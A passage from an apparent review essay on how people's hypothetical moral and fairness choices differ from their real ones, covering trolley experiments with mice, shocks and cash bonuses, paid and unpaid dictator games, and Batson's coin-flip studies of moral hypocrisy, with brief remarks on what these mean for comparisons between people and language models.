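Colman and colleagues object on different grounds that the students were never asked whether shocking the single mouse was right. The students rated other dilemmas, with human victims. No student made both a hypothetical and a real choice about the mice, so the experiment can't show how often the two choices contradict each other or how well one predicts the other.

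Evans and Brandt accept that, on average, people are more willing to sacrifice one for many when the consequences are real, but they deny that anyone has shown the questionnaire to predict those choices less accurately. Both claims can be true because average willingness can change without making the questionnaire less accurate. If live animals made everyone somewhat more willing to press the button, the average would shift, but the questionnaire would still identify the most reluctant students.

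The remaining criticisms concern what trolley dilemmas are for. Plunkett and Greene argue that their main use is to compare cases, not people. Most people approve of pulling the lever but disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, and researchers want to explain why the same person gives both answers. Plunkett and Greene write that criticising such dilemmas for failing to predict behavior is like criticising a visual illusion for failing to predict people's eyesight. Another group of critics stressed that people judge far more dilemmas than they ever face, so hypothetical answers matter as evidence of how we judge each other. Bostyn and Roets, who reply to both groups, largely agree. Both objections support using dilemmas to study moral judgment, but neither shows that a questionnaire can predict behavior.

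### Taking meals from children

The gap can also go in the opposite direction. In *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems*, Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014) staged a trolley dilemma at the University of Leicester with meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage. Participants read short biographies of the children and learned that the researchers had set aside enough money to buy each child a meal. A ball then rolled slowly across a screen towards photographs of five children, who would lose their meals if it hit them. Participants had 11 seconds to click a switch that would send the ball towards a sixth child instead. The researchers adjusted the donation to match the decisions, so the design involved no deception.

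Other participants read a description of the experiment and said whether they would click. The table compares their answers with the results from the experiment with mice. The intervals are rough calculations from the published percentages.

| Dilemma | Acted for real | Said they would act | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice, students in Ghent | 84% of 192 | 66% of 83 | +18 (7 to 29) |
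| Meals, British participants | 80% of 45 | 91% of 55 | −11 (−25 to 3) |
| Meals, Chinese participants | 49% of 61 | 73% of 45 | −24 (−42 to −6) |

Colman and colleagues present the meals experiment as showing the opposite of the mouse experiment. The evidence for this is weak among the British participants, because the interval for the gap between real and hypothetical choices includes zero. The gap is larger among the Chinese participants, but they did the hypothetical task in Chinese with no time limit and the real one in English with an 11-second limit, after which anyone undecided counted as refusing. Gold and colleagues themselves suggested that language and the time limit might explain the difference between the nationalities.

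If the reversal is genuine, the kind of harm may explain it. Bostyn and Roets point out that a shock inflicts harm, whereas the lost meal was a benefit that wouldn't have existed without the experiment. They also note that the children were on another continent. No one has tested this explanation by varying only the harm. For now, the direction of the gap between people's hypothetical and real choices in sacrificial dilemmas seems to depend on details that researchers studying language models could easily change without noticing.

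Participants in the meals experiment also rated how right or wrong it was to switch the lever, after deciding whether to do so. Leaving out neutral answers, 70% of British participants and 48% of Chinese participants called it right, close to the shares who had clicked. But participants may have adjusted their judgments to fit what they had just done, so the comparison probably understates the gap between judgment and action.

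Gold, Pulford and Colman (2015), in *Do as I say, don't do as I do*, then compared two ways of saving the five meals. Some participants could click the switch, and others could drag the single child's photograph into the path of the ball, which imitates pushing the man off the footbridge. More people thought it permissible to click than to drag, but participants were about equally willing to do either. The researchers caution that the non-significant difference in behavior doesn't prove people behaved the same way. People's judgments of whether the act was right were still related to what they did.

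Their explanation is that people can think an act right overall and still feel that it involves something discreditable, and that moral permission isn't people's only reason for acting. On this view, some of the gap between judgment and action comes from asking a narrow question about a decision that involves many considerations, and it doesn't require anyone to have abandoned a principle.

In the same study, observers thought it more right to act than the actors themselves did. This matters for the case of Dana, the hospital clerk, where a language model gave a verdict as an observer and then chose in Dana's place. The model switched both from judging to acting and from one point of view to another, and in people the change in point of view alone is enough to shift the verdict.

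### Human volunteers and other people's bonuses

In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) used people instead of mice and real shocks instead of bogus ones. Across two studies, 794 participants answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas. Two weeks later, they met three confederates of the researchers, who sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the confederates would get a painful but safe shock unless the participant walked up to the third and pressed a button on that person's shoulder.

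This time the hypothetical answers predicted the real choice. The researchers describe the prediction as moderate, although Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an essay for general readers. Because this study had four times as many people as the mouse experiment, its result makes it more likely that the earlier study missed a weak link. Another possible explanation is that dilemmas about human victims predict choices about humans better than choices about mice.

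Neither the participants' distance from the people they might harm nor those people's gender significantly affected their choices. The distance result contrasts with people's strong objection to pushing the man on the footbridge. However, the person on the third chair had agreed to be there, and redirecting a shock to a volunteer may seem less wrong than redirecting it to someone who had not agreed to take part. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets had once raised this objection to using human victims.

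Dickinson (*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, 2026) looked for a link between hypothetical and real choices over a much longer period. He returned to 301 people who had answered six hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier and gave them 15 new ones, in which bags of money replaced the people on the tracks. Each bag stood for another participant's $1 bonus, and each track held zero, one, three or five bags. The decision-maker's own $1 bonus was not at stake. Dickinson then picked a scenario at random, grouped the participants and paid or withheld the bonuses according to the decision-maker's choice.

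The experiment varied the numbers to expose choices that are hard to defend on any moral view, such as pulling the lever to destroy five bonuses and save none. Dickinson calls pulling the lever an immoral commission when it destroys more bonuses than leaving it alone, and calls leaving it alone an immoral omission when pulling it would have destroyed fewer. The second label is too broad, because it covers someone who refuses to destroy one person's bonus to save five, as a deontologist might.

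People who had made the loss-minimising choice in every hypothetical dilemma were 13 percentage points more likely to do so throughout the new task, after adjustment for age, sex and several other characteristics. This result is fairly secure (two-tailed p of about 0.006). People with a past immoral omission were 18 points more likely to commit a new one, but the published percentages imply that only about 14 of the 301 people committed one at all. For immoral commissions, strictly defined, the difference was 5 points and not significant.

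The scenarios closest to the trolley dilemma have bonuses on both tracks, so somebody has to lose. In these scenarios, a past record of consistently minimising losses added only 7 points, which was not significant on a conventional two-tailed test. The stronger result of 13 points came from a measure that included scenarios with one empty track, where everyone can keep their bonus and a wrong answer suggests inattention. Part of what stayed stable over four years may therefore be carefulness rather than a moral outlook. Dickinson adjusted for a six-question test of careful thinking, which was itself one of the best predictors of people's choices, but a short test can't fully measure how attentive a person is.

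Dickinson's results resemble those for the mice in one respect. Traits such as psychopathy and sadism had predicted harmful answers to the hypothetical dilemmas, but not more harmful choices when the bonuses were real. People with these traits may simply be more willing to endorse disturbing acts when they are hypothetical.

### Choosing differently the second time

After participants in the 2025 shock experiment watched the shocks that resulted from their first decision, they had to choose again with the same volunteers in front of them. About a third changed their decision. According to Bostyn, people's first decisions did not help predict their second.

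Anyone counting contradictions would conclude that a third of these people had no settled view and might even have been choosing at random. If 79% of people picked one option the first time, 79% picked it the second time, and the two choices were independent, 33% would switch by chance.

But most participants who switched said they wanted to spread the harm fairly, which required making opposite choices in the two rounds. One told the researchers, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." Redirecting the shock both times gives the single volunteer two shocks and the pair none, for a total of two. Doing nothing both times gives each of the pair two shocks, for a total of four. Switching gives each of the three people one shock. People who switched after first redirecting the shock therefore accepted one more shock than the minimum so that nobody would be shocked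 twice.

Other participants gave reasons that fit neither of the usual labels. Some thought that pain was easier to bear in company, so the pair could bear the shock better than the person sitting alone. Others felt that fate had assigned the seats and didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim. If participants left the pair to take the shock for either reason, most studies would classify them as deontologists.

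Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object in general to inferring people's reasoning from their choices. They argue that researchers who do this have to assume that people use only utilitarian or deontological reasoning, that each kind always leads to the same act, and that nobody makes mistakes. Without those assumptions, an even split between acting and refraining could come from people answering at random. The people who took turns in Ghent are a clear exception to the first assumption, because they cared about who had already suffered, which neither kind of reasoning covers.

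The reasons people give afterwards don't prove why they acted, and someone who switched on a whim might well mention fairness when asked. Researchers could test the fairness explanation by bringing in three new volunteers for the second round. If people switch to even out the harm, they should then mostly stop switching, since none of the newcomers has suffered yet. Hypocrisy is a poor explanation in any case, because the participants had nothing to gain from either option.

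## Sharing money when it is real and when it is imagined

In the dictator game, unlike in the trolley-style experiments, the person choosing has something to gain and nobody gets hurt. One person, the dictator, receives a sum of money (the endowment) and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has to accept that amount. The two stay anonymous, so a purely selfish dictator would give nothing, but most people give something. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, cite an earlier review in which dictators gave away 28.3% of the money on average and 36% of them gave nothing.

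Because each gift is a share of a known sum, researchers can express the hypothetical–real gap in percentage points of the endowment.

### From no money to one dollar

Amir, Rand and Gal (2012), in *Economic Games on the Internet*, recruited 756 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four games, played either for up to a dollar or for points worth nothing. In the dictator game, where one player decides how much to share with another, players gave away 43.8% on average when playing for points and 33.2% when playing for money.

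Payment made little difference in the other three games. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can reject the offer, which leaves both players with nothing. The average offer was 46.1% when unpaid and 49.7% when paid, a small difference in the opposite direction. Amir and colleagues found no significant difference in the public goods game, where four players contribute to a shared pot, or in the trust game, where one player sends money that triples on the way and the other decides how much to return.

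In the ultimatum game, even a selfish player has a reason to make a decent offer. The second player in the trust game gets nothing in return for giving money away, yet those amounts didn't change between imagined and real money either. This counts against the idea that people overstate their generosity only when giving is a pure cost. But with only about 95 people in each condition, the study could have missed a gap of several points.

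Ben-Ner, Kramer and Levy (2008) had found no average gap even in the dictator game. In *Economic and hypothetical dictator game experiments*, they describe average gifts of real and imaginary money as "remarkably similar". Some people's words matched their gifts better than others' did, which the researchers linked to personality. They concluded that extraverts are "all talk" and agreeable people are "for real".

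Bühren and Kundt (2015), in *Imagine being a nice guy*, gave 150 students in Hamburg three miniature dictator games. In each game, students chose between an equal split of 50 cents each and one alternative. The paid students knew the researchers would pay out one of their decisions. The table shows how many chose the equal split, calculated from the published counts of each type of chooser (one student fitted no type).

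| Alternative to 50 cents each | Chose equality, unpaid | Chose equality, paid |
|---|---|---|
| €1 for me, nothing for the other | 23 of 69 (33%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| 50 cents for me, €1 for the other | 35 of 69 (51%) | 30 of 80 (38%) |
| 50 cents for me, nothing for the other | 68 of 69 (99%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |

Unpaid students chose equality more often in all three games. In the second game, though, choosing equality cost the other person 50 cents and gained the chooser nothing, so it wasn't kind. Over the three games together, the unpaid students allotted the other person €1.41 on average and the paid students €1.36. The first two differences in the table could be due to chance, but the overall pattern probably isn't. Fifteen unpaid students chose equality every time, compared with two paid students. Imagining the money seems to have made these students favor equal shares more without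 making them much more generous.

### One pound and five pounds

Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*. They asked 1,195 people in the UK, recruited through the research website Prolific, to divide £1 in steps of 10p. Of these, 380 played for real money, 406 had a one-in-ten chance of payment and 409 were told the payments were hypothetical. Everyone had a 50% chance of ending up as the recipient, so even in the fully paid group a person's decision counted only half the time.

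All three groups gave about 42% on average, although the researchers had expected unpaid answers to be more generous. They had also expected unpaid answers to be more scattered, because people with nothing at stake might answer carelessly, but those answers were less scattered than the others. The share of people who gave between 40p and 60p was about 10 percentage points higher in the unpaid group than in the paid group. Unpaid people were slightly less likely to give everything. They may also have been less likely to give nothing, but that difference wasn't significant.

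The average gift stayed the same because two differences between the groups roughly cancelled out. The share of people giving exactly half was an estimated 5.7 percentage points higher in the unpaid group than in the paid group, and the share giving everything was 3.1 points lower. The extra even splits raise the average gift by about 2.9 points, and the missing full gifts lower it by 3.1.

Average giving was similar with and without payment, but an unpaid survey would underestimate how many people give everything, and perhaps how many give nothing. The narrower spread of unpaid answers also leaves less variation between individuals for a questionnaire to predict, and it increases Cohen's *d* for the same difference between averages.

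Researchers disagree about whether real or imaginary gifts vary more. Amir and colleagues found that real gifts were less spread out than imaginary ones. But when Brañas-Garza and colleagues repeated their own experiment in 2025 with 308 people and £5, the unpaid answers again clustered together.

This time the averages differed too, with paid dictators giving £1.57 (31.4%) and unpaid dictators £2.05 (41.1%), a gap of 9.7 percentage points. Paid dictators also chose selfishly more often and split the money evenly less often. The published figures imply that the change between the two experiments is unlikely to be chance, because the gap in the £1 experiment was close to zero and precisely measured. One significant result and one non-significant result would not on their own prove that two effects differ, as Evans and Brandt pointed out about the mice.

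People with a one-in-ten chance of payment gave £2.12 (42.4%), about the same as the unpaid group. Brañas-Garza and colleagues suggest that an expected 50p was too little to matter to participants. So even when some participants are really paid, people can give about the same as when the money is imaginary.

### Whether people believe that the money is imaginary

In a further experiment, Brañas-Garza and colleagues asked 299 people how likely they thought anyone was to receive real money from the £5 game. Nobody would, but the instructions conveyed this in three different ways.

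| Wording | Average estimated chance of real money | Sure there was none |
|---|---|---|
| "Imagine" dividing the money | 40% | 10% |
| Payments are "hypothetical" | 30% | under 30% |
| "Unfortunately, the money you earn is not real" | 10% | 70% |

Some of this doubt may come from the slider people used to answer. It started at zero, and anyone who left it there got a prompt to respond, so a person who was certain had to move it away and then back to zero. The slider can't explain the differences between wordings, since everyone used the same one.

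The researchers say that people's gifts matched their beliefs about payment. The evidence for this is thin, because only 24 people were sure or nearly sure of payment, and they did not give significantly less than the others. The wording had a clearer effect. People who read "hypothetical" gave £1.64, and those who read that the money was not real gave £2.03. But the earlier £5 experiment also used the word "hypothetical", and people there gave £2.05. Asking about payment just before the decision may have made people wonder whether the money was real after all.

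This is the reverse of the problem in the mouse experiment, where many students facing a supposedly real choice doubted that any shocks would follow. In both cases, doubt makes the real and hypothetical choices more alike, which can hide part of the gap. The published version, *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), suggests that such confusion could explain why unpaid experiments often give results similar to paid ones. Amir and colleagues may have found a gap with only a dollar at stake because they admitted only people who had correctly answered questions about how they would be paid.

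### Why a fair answer is cheap

The usual explanation for generous answers about imagined money is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Someone who says they would share an imagined £5 equally looks fair to the researcher, and perhaps to themselves, without giving up any money. When the money is real, the same answer costs them £2.50. If this explanation is right, the gap should widen as the sum grows, which matches the change from £1 to £5.

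If social desirability made people try to look as generous as possible, they should have given everything away more often when the money was imagined. In the £1 experiment, a few people gave everything away, and this was more common when the money was real. Social desirability fits better if the answer that looks good is an equal split. Some of Bühren and Kundt's unpaid students chose equality even when it left the other person worse off, which also suggests this.

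Two other explanations also predict a cluster at the even split. Some people may sincerely dislike unequal outcomes and follow that preference once it costs them nothing. Others may pay little attention and settle on half because it is the obvious answer. Researchers could separate social desirability from the other two by leaving everybody unpaid and varying whether anyone could link the answers to the people who gave them. Only a wish to make a good impression on others should then change the answers. (The psychologist Daniel Batson's coin-flip task tests whether people try to look fair when the reward is real.)

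### Unpaid against paid, and small sums against large ones

Larney and colleagues studied how sharing changes when real stakes go from small to large. They combined 31 comparisons from 21 papers, covering 3,233 people. They left out all experiments with imaginary stakes, so their results don't measure the effect of moving from imaginary to real money.

In the dictator game, people gave a slightly smaller share when the sum was larger (*d* = 0.15, 95% interval 0.02 to 0.27). In the ultimatum game, the effect was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, perhaps because a low offer becomes riskier as the sum grows. Judging by the published standard errors, individual gifts in the £1 experiment had a standard deviation of roughly 20 percentage points of the endowment. A *d* of 0.15 would then be about 3 points, much less than the gap of about 10 points that some researchers found between hypothetical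 and real gifts.

The effect seemed to grow with the difference between the sums. Larney and colleagues fitted this line for the dictator game:

*d* = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(larger sum ÷ smaller sum)

A fivefold increase gives a *d* of about 0.12, and a hundredfold increase gives 0.44. The slope is uncertain because the two comparisons with a hundredfold difference, both from one study that used Bangladeshi taka, had effects of 1.10 and −0.10.

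By this formula, raising the stakes from £1 to £5 should have reduced paid gifts by two or three points, but they fell by about 11. Perhaps £1 was too little to feel real, so going to £5 was partly a change from imaginary to real money. The steady average in the unpaid groups supports this. But the researchers ran the two experiments four years apart with different people, whose average age was 32 in the first and 45 in the second. Age probably doesn't explain the drop, since older people gave slightly more in the £1 experiment, but other differences between the samples could have contributed.

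The size of the sum also affects comparisons between people and language models. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models in both games with different amounts of money. Four models were consistently more generous than human players and two were consistently less generous. For the other four, the comparison depended on the amount.

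### Similar averages and different treatment effects

In *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, Fitzgerald (2024) argues that showing that paid and unpaid people give the same amount on average isn't enough to justify running the next experiment without payment, because most experiments measure the effect of some change, such as a new description of the recipient. That effect could differ between the two groups even if their averages match.

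In this invented example, some dictators learn that the recipient is short of money. The figures are average gifts as a percentage of the endowment.

| | Ordinary game | Recipient short of money | Effect of the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| Unpaid | 40 | 42 | +2 |

In the ordinary game, payment makes no difference. Yet an unpaid experiment would find that the description hardly matters, when it raises real gifts by 15 points. Fitzgerald writes the general case as

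gift = α + β₁*D* + β₂*S* + β₃(*D* × *S*) + error,

where *D* is 1 if the dictator reads the description and *S* is 1 if nobody gets paid. In the example, α is 40, β₁ is 15, β₂ is 0 and β₃ is −13. Comparing paid and unpaid people in the ordinary game reveals only β₂. To learn whether the description works equally well in both conditions, researchers need β₃, which means running all four versions. Averaging the two columns doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting difference of −6.5 mixes β₂ with half of β₃.

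Fitzgerald also reanalysed a €5 dictator game with 348 participants, some of whom started with the money in their own envelope and some with it in the other person's. Unpaid participants gave 9.3 points more on average than paid ones. The effect of starting with the money in one's own envelope was 9.5 points lower among unpaid participants, but the 95% interval for this difference runs from about −20 to +1, so the result is only suggestive. Detecting such differences reliably takes much larger samples.

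In a vaccination study that Fitzgerald cites, what people said about getting vaccinated correlated strongly with whether they did. Yet an incentive based on donations made people less willing to say they would get vaccinated and more likely to do it. So even when people's words predict their actions well, an intervention may affect the two differently.

The published version, by Fitzgerald (2026), adds another reason to care about the cluster at the even split. If inattentive people answer "half" whenever the money is imaginary, they will do so however the researcher describes the game. Their answers are less scattered, but they also don't respond to the treatment. The paper extends the argument to correlations and to differences between groups. If unpaid questions change physicians' answers more than students', a comparison of the two groups will be wrong even if payment makes little difference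 on average. A comparison between people and language models could go wrong in the same way.

### Fairness gaps beside harm gaps

The table compares the dictator games with FeldmanHall and colleagues' shock experiments. For the shock experiments, it shows the share of the £20 that people gave up to protect the other person.

| Experiment | Endowment | Given up, imagined | Given up, real | Gap in points |
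|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and colleagues | $1 | 43.8% | 33.2% | 10.6 |
| Bühren and Kundt, €1 or an equal split | €1 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 6.7 |
| Brañas-Garza and colleagues, first experiment | £1 | about 42% | about 42% | about 0 |
| Brañas-Garza and colleagues, second experiment | £5 | 41.1% | 31.4% | 9.7 |
| Shocks, short text against the real task | £20 | 92% | 37% | 55 |
| Shocks, same people and same format | £20 | 28% | 21% | 7 |

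People kept £1.53 when the choice was imagined and £12.52 when it was real, a gap of 55 points. This is five times as large as any of the fairness gaps, and it is the only gap in the table where the two groups answered in different formats. In the experiment that used the same format for both groups, the gap was 7 points, which is within the range of the dictator games. Its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 12 points, so the gap for pain could still be somewhat larger or smaller than the gap for unfairness.

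The dictator games in the table can't show how many people would contradict themselves, because different people made the real and imaginary choices.

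## Experiments in which people break the standard they endorse

Daniel Batson's experiments avoid this difficulty because each participant makes a real choice and then judges it. Like the scenario about Dana, the hospital clerk, they compare what someone thinks is right with what that person does.

*Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell participants that the study is about how rewards affect performance and that there are two jobs to do. One is easy and earns a raffle ticket with a chance to win $30, while the other is dull and earns nothing. The participant decides alone, behind a closed door, which job to take and which to give to another person. That person won't learn that anybody chose, and the two won't meet.

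*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reports three small studies of this kind with 80 female undergraduates. In Study 1, the researchers didn't mention morality. Of the 20 participants, 16 took the good job, and only one said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do. So at least 15 of the 20 (75%, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 89%) did something they wouldn't call moral.

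That is a high contradiction rate, but the people who took the good job didn't judge themselves very harshly. On a scale from 1 (not morally right) to 9 (morally right), they rated their choice 4.4 on average, just below the midpoint. The few who gave the good job away rated their choice 8.4. Most participants seem to have thought taking the good job was less than admirable rather than wrong. They gave these ratings after choosing, when they had a reason to judge themselves leniently.

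### How many people ignored the coin

In Study 2 the researchers told participants that most people thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, and left them a coin in a sealed plastic wrapper. Ten of the 20 flipped it, and nine of those ten got the good job. Sie reports that 90% of those who did not flip it also took the good job. About 18 of the 20 therefore got it, compared with 16 of 20 when nobody had mentioned fairness, so offering a fair procedure did not help the other person.

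The chance that a fair coin favours the flipper in at least nine of ten flips is 11/1024, or about 1%, so some participants almost certainly ignored the result or flipped again until they won. The share who got the good job was well above 50%, but with only ten flips the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from about 60% to 98%.

That share also understates how often people cheated when they had a reason to, because about half of those who flip will win honestly. If *c* is the fraction of losers who take the good job anyway, the share *s* of all flippers who end up with it is

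*s* = ½ + ½*c*, so *c* = 2*s* − 1.

For the ten participants who flipped the coin in Batson's experiment, *s* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.8. We would expect about five of them to lose the flip by chance, and four of those five would have ignored the result.

Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, ran the task online with much larger samples, totaling 1,151 people. The better job was five minutes of arithmetic, and the worse one was 20 minutes. In two of their three studies, people who chose to flip a coin used their own and reported the result. The table applies the formula to those two studies and to Batson's.

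| Experiment | People who flipped | Got the better job | Implied share of losers who ignored the coin (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raffle task, 1997 | 10 | 90% | 80% (19 to 96) |
| Arithmetic task, first study | 101 | 68% | 37% (17 to 53) |
| Arithmetic task, third study | 242 | 69% | 39% (27 to 50) |

The online studies confirm that people cheat on the coin, but suggest that most people who lose the flip accept the result. Batson's nine out of ten is compatible with this, because if the true share were 69%, at least nine of ten people would still get the good job about 13% of the time. But his later experiments gave similarly lopsided results, so the difference may come from the jobs on offer or the setting. In the second online study, a computer did the randomising, and 88% of 233 people ended up with the short task. The formula works there only if the computer favoured neither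 task.

The coin provides a baseline for honest behaviour without a separate control group. If everyone who flips follows the result, about half should get the better job, and any excess beyond chance is cheating. The coin alone can't show which people in the group cheated, because anyone who reports winning may have won.

### Labels, mirrors and reminders

In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) tested two possible explanations for how people who ignore the coin still think of themselves as fair. One was that people might misread what they have done, for instance by being vague about which side of the coin stood for which job. To prevent this, the researchers labelled the sides to show whether the participant or the other person would get the good job. The result still wasn't fair.

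People might instead avoid comparing what they do with what they think is right. Experiments in the 1970s had suggested that a mirror makes people more aware of themselves and less likely to cheat, so Batson and colleagues hung one on the wall. According to Sie, people who flipped the coin in front of the mirror no longer got the good job more often than expected by chance. Among those who didn't flip, the share taking the good job fell to 62%.

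The third study in the series is the most interesting, because the mirror had the opposite effect. This time the researchers didn't bring up fairness before the choice. Participants facing the mirror behaved less morally, and their standards moved to fit their behaviour. Of about 14 such people, four said that the most moral thing was to take the good job oneself, and five said there was no morally right way to divide the jobs. (Sie gives the total as 14, but the four answers that she lists add up to 15.)

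The mirror narrowed the gap between judgment and behaviour in both studies, by improving the behaviour in one and lowering the standard in the other. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of good conduct. This also applies to language models, since a model that rates everything it does as acceptable has no gap.

The mirror result is uncertain because it comes from small groups, and a better-known claim of the same kind has since failed a large test. In a 2008 experiment by Mazar, Amir and Ariely, people could earn more by overstating how many number puzzles they had solved. Those who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments reported 1.45 fewer solved puzzles than those who had recalled ten books from high school (*d* = 0.48). The *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* describes 25 repetitions of the experiment with 5,786 people. In the main analysis, which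 covered 19 of them and 4,674 people, those who recalled the commandments reported 0.11 more puzzles. The 95% interval runs from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, so the largest reduction it includes is about a sixteenth of the original one.

The replication failed to confirm that this reminder makes people cheat less. It didn't test mirrors, and it doesn't show that people cheat less than researchers had thought. But the reminder and mirror experiments both attributed a large change in conduct to a brief cue, so the mirror result needs a replication of similar size before anyone relies on it.

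Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, dealt with a different weakness in the earlier coin experiment. People who got the good job after flipping had rated their conduct 7.11 out of 9 on average, while people who took it without flipping rated theirs 3.56. The first group seems to have taken moral credit for a flip that many of them had ignored. But it also included people who had won the flip honestly, who were entitled to rate themselves highly and could have raised the average.

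To distinguish cheats from honest winners, the researchers put coloured labels on the coin and watched each flip through a tiny opening in the paper that covered a window. People who flipped, lost and took the good job anyway rated their conduct 5.56 on average, while people who took it without flipping averaged 3.89. Cheats therefore thought better of themselves than openly selfish people did, but the difference was smaller than the earlier figures suggested. If the earlier experiment had four cheats who also averaged 5.56, its five honest winners must have averaged about 8.35.

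In the same two studies, the researchers found no support for the objection that people falsify the result of the coin flip because they aren't thinking about social standards. The presence of people who won the flip honestly also didn't explain why measures of personal moral responsibility had failed to predict who would act morally.

### Whether people intend to cheat

Batson interpreted these experiments as being about motives. In *Moral masquerades* (2008), he distinguishes moral integrity, where the goal is to be moral, from moral hypocrisy, where the goal is to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifice that being moral requires. He reports little evidence of integrity and considerable evidence of hypocrisy.

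One of the variations that Sie describes supports him. When participants expected the other person to find out how the jobs had been assigned, 80% used the coin instead of 50%, but the division of the jobs stayed about the same, so people looked fairer without acting more fairly. Dong and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from online studies in which they led some participants to feel morally superior to others. Those participants were less likely to take the short task openly, but no less likely to cheat after choosing the coin. The evidence that they were less likely to take the short task openly is weak in the first study, where the effect depended on how much people valued being moral (p = 0.04) and wasn't significant separately among those who valued it highly or those who valued it less.

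By contrast, a later experiment by Batson's own group suggests that most participants who opted for a coin flip meant to abide by it. They could flip the coin themselves or let the experimenter do it, and 80% chose the experimenter. Somebody who wants only to look fair should prefer to flip in private, because a result that the experimenter has seen is hard to ignore. The share choosing the experimenter's flip fell to 25% when the researchers added that mistakes on the dull job would bring mild but uncomfortable electric shocks, and half of all participants then took the good job without a flip.

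Batson's group called this "overpowered integrity". On this account, people sincerely intend to be fair but give up when the personal sacrifice becomes too large. Batson didn't think this reflected much better on them. Sie quotes Batson and Thompson as saying that setting morality aside whenever it requires personal sacrifice is "tantamount to having no real principles at all". That seems too strong. Even without the shocks, people who accept a coin flip take a 50% chance of losing the raffle ticket and doing the dull job. If they accept that risk but refuse a worse one, they have a principle that they follow up to a point, much like the deciders who would shock a stranger for 50p but not for 5p.

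Lin and Miller reinterpreted the coin experiments in 2021. According to *We All Want to Be Good*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the two researchers, people who flip the coin don't plan to disregard it. They hope to win, which would give them both the good job and a clear conscience. They look for an excuse only after losing, when they reason that the flip was optional and they could have taken the good job from the start.

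Lin and Miller tested different parts of this account in four studies. In the first, people rated how happy each outcome would make them on a seven-point scale: 5.91 for getting the better task through a coin flip, 5.24 for taking it directly and 3.58 for losing it through a flip. In the second, 495 of 804 people (62%) let a randomiser decide who would get a task with a possible $10 bonus, although they knew the result would be final. In the third, people thought ignoring a flip was more justifiable if the flip had been optional.

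In the last study, 54% of participants used an optional randomiser. Most of those who lost then assigned the tasks as if following the result, and about half of these did so honestly. Some people un-clicked the randomiser after losing, then took the better task as if they had never tried it. Winners were much less likely to un-click, so carelessness doesn't explain the un-clicking.

The 62% figure is the hardest to reconcile with Batson's original reading. If people flip a coin because they can ignore the result, far fewer should agree to a binding flip. About as many agreed to the binding flip as to the optional one, although these were two separate studies. The figure doesn't prove that people care about fairness for its own sake. Someone who cares only about appearances might risk a bonus on a coin flip to look fair, particularly after being reminded, as these participants were, that a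 coin flip is the fairest method.

*Moral hypocrisy: Self-deception or impression management?*, which covers four studies with 320 people, directly conflicts with Lin and Miller's results. It reports that people would let a coin determine their payoffs only if they could fudge the result, and concludes from this that hypocrites know what they are doing rather than deceiving themselves. It also links hypocrisy to valuing conformity, which fits a wish to look good to others. Lin and Miller's single study of binding flips had more than twice as many participants as these four combined. But the two teams used different tasks and stakes, and Batson's figures suggest that the appeal of a binding flip depends heavily on what the loser has to put up with.

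Some people probably flip the coin intending to cheat, while others change their minds when they lose. The proportions probably depend on how much people lose by following the coin. Yu and colleagues (2022) found a link between hypocrisy scores and guilt when people chose whether to profit from a stranger's shocks, which suggests that the group who change their minds isn't small. In a later analysis of the same people, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues found that those with higher hypocrisy scores squeezed a handle less hard for a stranger's benefit, even after choosing to help. This resembles choosing to flip the coin and then not following it, but it could equally come from a weak intention or from a sincere one that faded.

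Researchers can't tell a planned deception from a change of heart by the contradiction rate alone, because in both cases the person flips a coin, loses, and takes the good job anyway. They would have to vary the timing or how much the person stands to lose by being fair. Batson's group varied the timing by letting participants accept the experimenter's coin flip before anyone knew the result. That experiment is worth repeating with several hundred people and a range of potential losses.

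### Whether the standard is really theirs

The philosopher Sie accepts that people cheat on the coin flip but doubts that taking the good job breaks a principle they hold. All the interpretations so far assume that participants really believe the jobs should be assigned by chance, but Sie thinks the experimenters may have suggested this idea to them.

She imagines two people who kneel at the same moment to help somebody pick up spilled groceries and both see an expensive bracelet on the ground. It would be awkward for either of them to grab it, since both know they have an equal claim. If the second person arrives a moment later, though, the first is simply lucky. Offering to toss a coin for it would then be generous, but few people would think it a duty.

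Batson's participants are more like the person who got there first. They never meet the other participant, who won't know that anyone made a choice. Raising the question of fairness implies that both people have an equal claim to the good job, but the rest of the situation suggests that one of them has been lucky. On Sie's view, participants who call the coin flip "most moral" may mean that it is the most admirable choice. If so, they can take the good job without breaking any rule they live by or think others should live by.

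This explains Study 1 well. People who feel that they could have done better but haven't done anything terrible might give a rating like 4.4. Sie also offers another interpretation of the study in which the mirror seemed to lower people's standards. Perhaps greater self-awareness gave participants a more honest view of which principle applied, rather than leading them to invent an excuse.

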